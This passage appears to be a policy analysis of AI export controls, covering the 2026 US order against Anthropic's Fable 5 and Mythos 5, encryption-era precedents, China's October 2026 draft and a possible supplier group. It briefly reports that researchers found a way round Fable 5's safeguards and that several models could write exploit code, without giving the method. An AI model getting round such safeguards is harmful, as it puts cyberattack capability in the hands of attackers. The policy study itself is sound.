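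The companies in the accord have now agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will see whether the companies meet at least some of these deadlines. But the auditors report to each company's own board, so a supplier won't learn from the audits whether its rivals are complying unless the companies publish the findings or give them to a body they all trust.

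The speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy. Return to the game in which cheating pays 5, and suppose the companies play it every month for a year. A cheat gets 5 a month until its rival finds out and drops its own safeguards, after which both get 2. Honest companies get 4 a month, or 48 over the year. If the rival takes *k* months to find out, the cheat gets

5*k* + 2(12 − *k*) = 24 + 3*k*,

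which is more than 48 only if *k* is above 8. If the companies expect to compete over this capability for only six months, cheating pays once it goes unnoticed for more than four. Quarterly tests would deter a cheat in both cases, but an annual audit might not in either. Losing government contracts or access to shared warnings would be a better punishment than a rival's decision to drop its own safeguards.

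Repeated checks are much less useful against the publication of model weights. Everyone notices when a company publishes them, but punishment can't undo the release. An agreement about open weights therefore needs to require a test before publication and enough notice for the other members to object or for defenders to prepare.

An agreement can fail long before anyone formally leaves it. Members may start to miss audit dates, hide more of their reports or redefine a capability so that a new model falls just below the limit. They may stop sending warnings, or send ones too vague to use. A customer banned by one member may get the same help from another, even after the second member has been warned. Several members may also cite the same careless outsider as their reason for loosening safeguards, which is especially worrying because each decision makes the next easier to defend.

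By the end of November 2026, Amodei had concluded that the only way to make every company comply was "to mandate it in law", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than small ones. Exempting models well below the dangerous level of capability would address much of that objection. A small company that publishes a model above that level would still need to comply, because a single release would make the capability available to everyone.

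## Licensing AI models as exports

Under export control law, a government can require every supplier on its territory to get a licence before sending certain goods or technical knowledge abroad. In 2026 the United States applied such controls to two AI models, and China proposed applying them to many more. Legislators wrote these laws with machines, blueprints and disks in mind. Officials now have to apply them to a product that anyone can copy for almost nothing, and that people can use from another continent without receiving a copy.

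### What a licence has to define

A government must first decide what counts as exporting a model. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers controls on the weights, on the dangerous content a model produces, and on any use of the running model.

Sending a model's weights abroad is the clearest case of an export, since it resembles sending a blueprint. But customers of a closed model never receive its weights, so a licence requirement covering only weights would hardly affect them. The requirement would affect some of the developer's own staff, because American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a *deemed export*. An engineer on a temporary work visa counts as a foreign person, but a permanent resident does not.

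Controls on a model's outputs would target the danger most directly. American export rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which might cover working attack code. But a company cannot apply for a licence for an answer before it knows the question, so it would have to rely on filters.

Lawyers disagree most about hosted access. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of software as no export if no technology or source code was transferred. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy some of a model's ability by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program,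 yet showing a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. That is a fair legal analogy, although distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code.

The licensing threshold can depend on the computing power used in training, the model's size or what the model can do. A company can calculate the first two before release, but they don't show whether the model is dangerous. Testing the model's abilities does show this, but it takes more work and leaves more room for argument. Exemptions usually cover trusted countries, vetted companies and material that is already public.

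Breaches are harder to detect than with machinery because files don't pass through customs. For weights, a government has to rely on company records, informants and finding copies where there shouldn't be any. For a hosted service, it can inspect account records, but an internet address shows roughly where a user is, not the user's nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) therefore advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks.

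### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried to license easily copied software before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, as a munition. From 1992 companies could get quick approval to export ordinary software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so an attacker who tries them one by one needs about

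2^(*n* − 1)

attempts on average. For 40 bits that is roughly 550 billion, which was already within reach. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

Publication undermined the controls. Phil Zimmermann released his free encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him but dropped the case in January 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

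Foreign competitors also undermined the export controls on encryption. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. That May a panel of federal appeal judges sided with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who argued that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme restrained it unlawfully. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed most of the rules in January 2000, before a final decision.

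Because of the export controls, many ordinary products shipped with weak encryption for years. In 2015, after the controls had ended, researchers showed that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use the old export-strength keys.

Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of computing, whereas a good programmer could write encryption software from a published method. Fewer foreign suppliers can therefore replace one that a government restricts, which makes AI easier to control in this respect. But once somebody publishes a model's weights, the model spreads as easily as PGP did.

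### The foreign availability test

American export rules use the term *foreign availability* for the problem that ended the encryption controls. It exists when a country can actually get a comparable item from outside the United States in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. Published model weights can be copied, so quantity is no obstacle. The remaining question is whether the foreign model is comparable in quality, and for misuse it need only be good enough for the harmful task.

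The President can keep a control despite a finding of foreign availability if lifting it would harm national security. American officials then try to persuade the other country to restrict its own supply. President Clinton's order of November 1996 exempted encryption from the foreign availability test altogether, on the grounds that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that officials could not debate the matter publicly without revealing secrets.

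The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets a looser test for new technologies. Before officials add one to the control list, they must consider its development abroad and whether a control would limit its spread. Congress also stated in the law that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when foreign sources are plentiful.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use either model.

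| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The order arrives at 5:21 pm Washington time; Anthropic switches both models off for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask for the evidence and criteria behind the order |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, sues the government |
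| 26 June | Approved organisations may use Mythos 5 again; Fable 5 stays off |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public consultation. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before supplying the models to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located".

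Lutnick cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence users in certain countries. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that China and Russia were among the countries that concerned him. Neither power explains very well why the order also covered Canadians and Britons, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person.

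The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic said the technique revealed only a few minor software flaws. According to International Business Times UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026), a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

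Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the order to suspend foreigners' access cut off Americans too. Its other models stayed available. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

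The letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". When he lifted the controls four days later, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

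Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller list of the company's promises. It promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff and computing for government tests, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and help with a voluntary industry-wide standard. Most of these promises concern future models and go well beyond the flaw that prompted the order.

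No court decided whether the order was lawful. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion argued that no existing control category covered access to a model in the cloud. Legion dropped the case once its access returned, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future administration could therefore try the same method, and the next company would face the same legal uncertainty.

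### GPT-5.6 and voluntary early access

OpenAI's next launch was delayed without any licence requirement. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI began a preview with about 20 organisations on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. After further government testing, it released the model to the public on 9 July.

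The request fitted loosely into a framework that President Trump had ordered on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system under which developers can:

- ask whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model", using a classified threshold set by the National Security Agency;
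- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic before the process meant to identify dangerous models existed. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) concludes that officials had almost certainly not finished working out the threshold by then.

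Shortly before GPT-5.6's public launch, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official cited the clause on mandatory licensing in Trump's order. That clause establishes only that nothing in its own section authorises a licensing requirement, and the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from a different law. A company whose rival has just lost its two best models may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request. OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

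### What restricting one supplier achieved

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do this, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The order therefore removed one of many sources of this particular behaviour.

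Only Kimi K2.7 matters for the foreign availability test, since the other models are American, but one foreign model may be enough. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. Its tests covered only the behaviour in the report, so they don't show that Kimi K2.7 could do everything Mythos 5 could, and it almost certainly couldn't. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the members of Congress asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

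A short suspension is easier to defend. On 12 June officials may not have known how much the technique unlocked. If it gave access to the full abilities of the underlying model, anyone with a Fable 5 account might have had something close to Mythos 5. A few days offline to find out could be justified even if the technique was probably harmless. This is a much weaker reason to cut off the vetted users of Mythos 5 for two weeks, because they already had those abilities with the company's permission and were using them to find flaws.

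The affair led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming work. Accounts of the days before the order conflict, so it is unclear whether officials could have got the same fix by asking for it.

The day after the order, the rival developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that users anywhere could download and run it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe this and two other releases as responses to the order. Z.ai can't have trained a model overnight, so at most the order affected the timing and the advertising. They are more convincing when they argue that foreign governments and companies learned that American services could disappear without notice. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends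 mixed signals* (2026) likewise argues that such volatile control undermines global safety.

### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of some and require licences for others. For large models, the newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) explains, a licence would cover the weights and also private technical knowledge such as source code, architecture and ways to speed up training. A model would need one if it met any of three conditions:

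- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on recognised measures, which include performance, usage, safety and training efficiency.

In October, no released Chinese model was thought to have passed the computing threshold. The largest training run had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four of the models had more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

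A model can pass the size threshold and stay far below the computing one because many Chinese models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. If a model with two trillion parameters uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens, *C* is about 9 × 10^24. If it used all two trillion every time, *C* would be 3.6 × 10^26. A limit on computing alone would therefore miss most of China's largest models.

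A developer can avoid a size limit by building a model slightly below it. None of Z.ai's models had reached two trillion parameters, although GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building attacks. Only the top-ten condition would probably cover GLM-5.3, and the draft does not name the ranking body. Larger models will often exceed the size limit, however. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

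Separate entries deal more directly with misuse. The draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven production of malicious code and require a licence for some AI tools that find software flaws. It would also ban exports of models trained on the country's most sensitive data. It isn't clear how officials would classify a general-purpose model that can find software flaws.

China's commerce ministry said in answers republished by the technology site ITHome (2026) that the controls would not apply to technology that is already public, or when foreigners use a Chinese model through a programming interface, website or app. Installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, but a company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. A company that publishes AI technology as open source could also get one, with approval issued more or less on filing.

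An automatic licence creates a record, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether the model is dangerous. A developer could still publish weights almost as easily as before, and attackers could keep using Chinese hosted services. ChinaTalk classes the controls on leading models as aimed mainly at protecting intellectual property, which fits these exemptions. Exempting what is already public also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

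One part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it, even if the deal was already under way. The ministry's form also covers exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source publication, according to ChinaTalk.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) still described the catalogue as a draft. It said only the registration duty was in force and warned companies not to rely on the proposed exemptions yet.

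### Earlier rules and bills compared

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used the same 10^26 threshold but exempted published weights. It required a licence to send the weights of closed models above the threshold to most countries, unless the models were less powerful than the best open-weight model. This second exemption was a kind of foreign availability test, because fewer closed models would need a licence as open models improved. In May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements applied, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

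| | US rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations | Two named models from one company | Any model that meets one of three conditions |
| Sending weights abroad | Licence for most destinations | Licence for every destination | Licence, automatic in some cases |
| Hosted access for foreigners | Not covered | Licence for every foreign person | Not covered |
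| Publishing weights | Exempt | Not at issue | Automatic licence |
| Present state | Rescinded | Lifted after 18 days | Draft, with registration in force |

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to address the gap on hosted access. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown see the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The bill would not by itself put any AI model on the control list, so officials would still have to specify which models it covers.

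In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would instead require developers of the largest models to submit them to a government testing programme before deployment, whether the customers are American or foreign. This addresses misuse better than an export licence does, because an attacker may live in the same country as the supplier. Both bills lapse in January 2027 if the present Congress does not pass them.

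### Speech, competition and the choice of customers

Bernstein's argument about encryption applies to AI with some force, since weights and source code are information that people publish partly to share ideas. American export rules already exempt most published software. The government can reply that a model also performs tasks, and that a licence aimed at its ability to attack computers need not depend on the ideas it expresses. The Supreme Court never settled the question in the 1990s cases. A law with narrow criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge would have a better chance of surviving in court than a letter with no stated standard.

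Officials might also use licences to punish a company for its views. In a dispute separate from the export order, over Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work, a federal court ruled for the company on its free speech claim (*Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order*, 2026). Rozenshtein notes that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Such suspicions would be easier to check if the government applied one published test to every supplier.

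One objection to licensing, based on competition, is that it drives customers and engineers elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise must have other causes, since the June order came late and lasted 18 days. OpenRouter also doesn't represent the whole market. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that chip controls narrowed China's gap with the United States by pushing Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. The gap did narrow, but it might have narrowed faster without the controls, and ChinaTalk still considers China short of computing power compared with the United States.

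Their argument about staff is stronger, though they overstate the effect. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the engineers at leading American laboratories, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff there were born abroad. Many people born abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom the ban does not cover. Even so, losing a minority of the people who maintain a model's safeguards could be serious.

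OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Governments routinely do this for missiles, but missile buyers are few and mostly other governments. If officials list the approved customers for a general AI service, they can end up deciding which hospital or software company gets the best defence, and excluded firms will lobby to be added. The counterargument is that a company's own list has the same effect with less public accountability. Officials could set and publish the criteria, let AI companies use them to choose customers, and check a sample of the decisions.

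### Two national systems without shared rules

Suppose the United States refuses a share *a* of dangerous buyers and China refuses a share *b*. The share that both refuse, and who therefore get nothing from either country, lies between

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

The result depends heavily on whether the two countries refuse the same people.

| Dangerous buyers each country refuses | Both refuse, if the lists overlap as little as possible | Both refuse, if decisions are independent | Both refuse, if the lists are identical |
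|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 64% | 80% |

Rival governments may refuse different buyers, since each is likely to distrust the other's partners and trust its own. If two governments each refused a different 50 per cent of buyers, their licensing systems would look strict but could stop nobody, and would affect only which country makes the sale. Licensing is more likely to stop criminals, because both governments want to stop at least some of them.

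The present arrangements are weaker than the table assumes. China's draft would not deny anyone hosted access, and the American controls on Anthropic have ended. The Chinese ministry has also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China promotes, which looks more like an effort to build a market than to prevent misuse. As they stand, the two systems would affect who profits more than they would reduce misuse.

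That could change if China used its licences to test models before publication. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, and under the draft they would have to apply to an official before publishing one above the thresholds. If the official could withhold the automatic licence from a model that failed a test for cyber or biological misuse, China could control the release of open weights, the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. The United States has no general equivalent of this control.

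### What a supplier group for AI models would need

None of the existing supplier groups fits well. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Australia Group or the Missile Technology Control Regime. A new group would need China and the United States from the start, along with countries such as France and Britain, and eventually those that host large data centres. Without China, the group would exclude the main publishers of open weights.

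The group's list should describe abilities, such as taking over a simulated company network at an agreed success rate, because counts of operations and parameters go out of date and are easy to design around. Members would have to update the list every few months. A technical committee could propose changes that take effect unless, say, a third of the members object. This would prevent a single country from blocking changes, as one can in the missile regime.

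Members could apply the Australia Group's rule to trusted access by consulting any member that has refused a customer before supplying that customer themselves. This would do little about anonymous users of a public service, so members would need minimum safeguards for those users instead.

A member could promise to test any open-weight model above the threshold before allowing its publication, and to give the other members perhaps 60 days' notice. The notice could be shorter if another member already had a public model with the same ability. To protect trade secrets, the notice would need to contain only the test result.

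Compliance with this part of the agreement would be unusually easy to check. Every member can download a published model and repeat the test, which is far simpler than inspecting a foreign missile depot. Members can also buy access to hosted services and test those. They could not inspect models that a company or an army keeps to itself, so the group could limit supply to others but not secret development.

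Biology may be the easiest place to begin. China's October draft would also ban exports of certain technology involving dangerous microbes, and American officials have discussed biological threats from AI in their talks with Beijing. Neither country can expect a pathogen to stay outside its borders, so each has reason to want the other's companies to refuse as well. Limits on cyber tools are harder to negotiate because both governments use these tools against each other.
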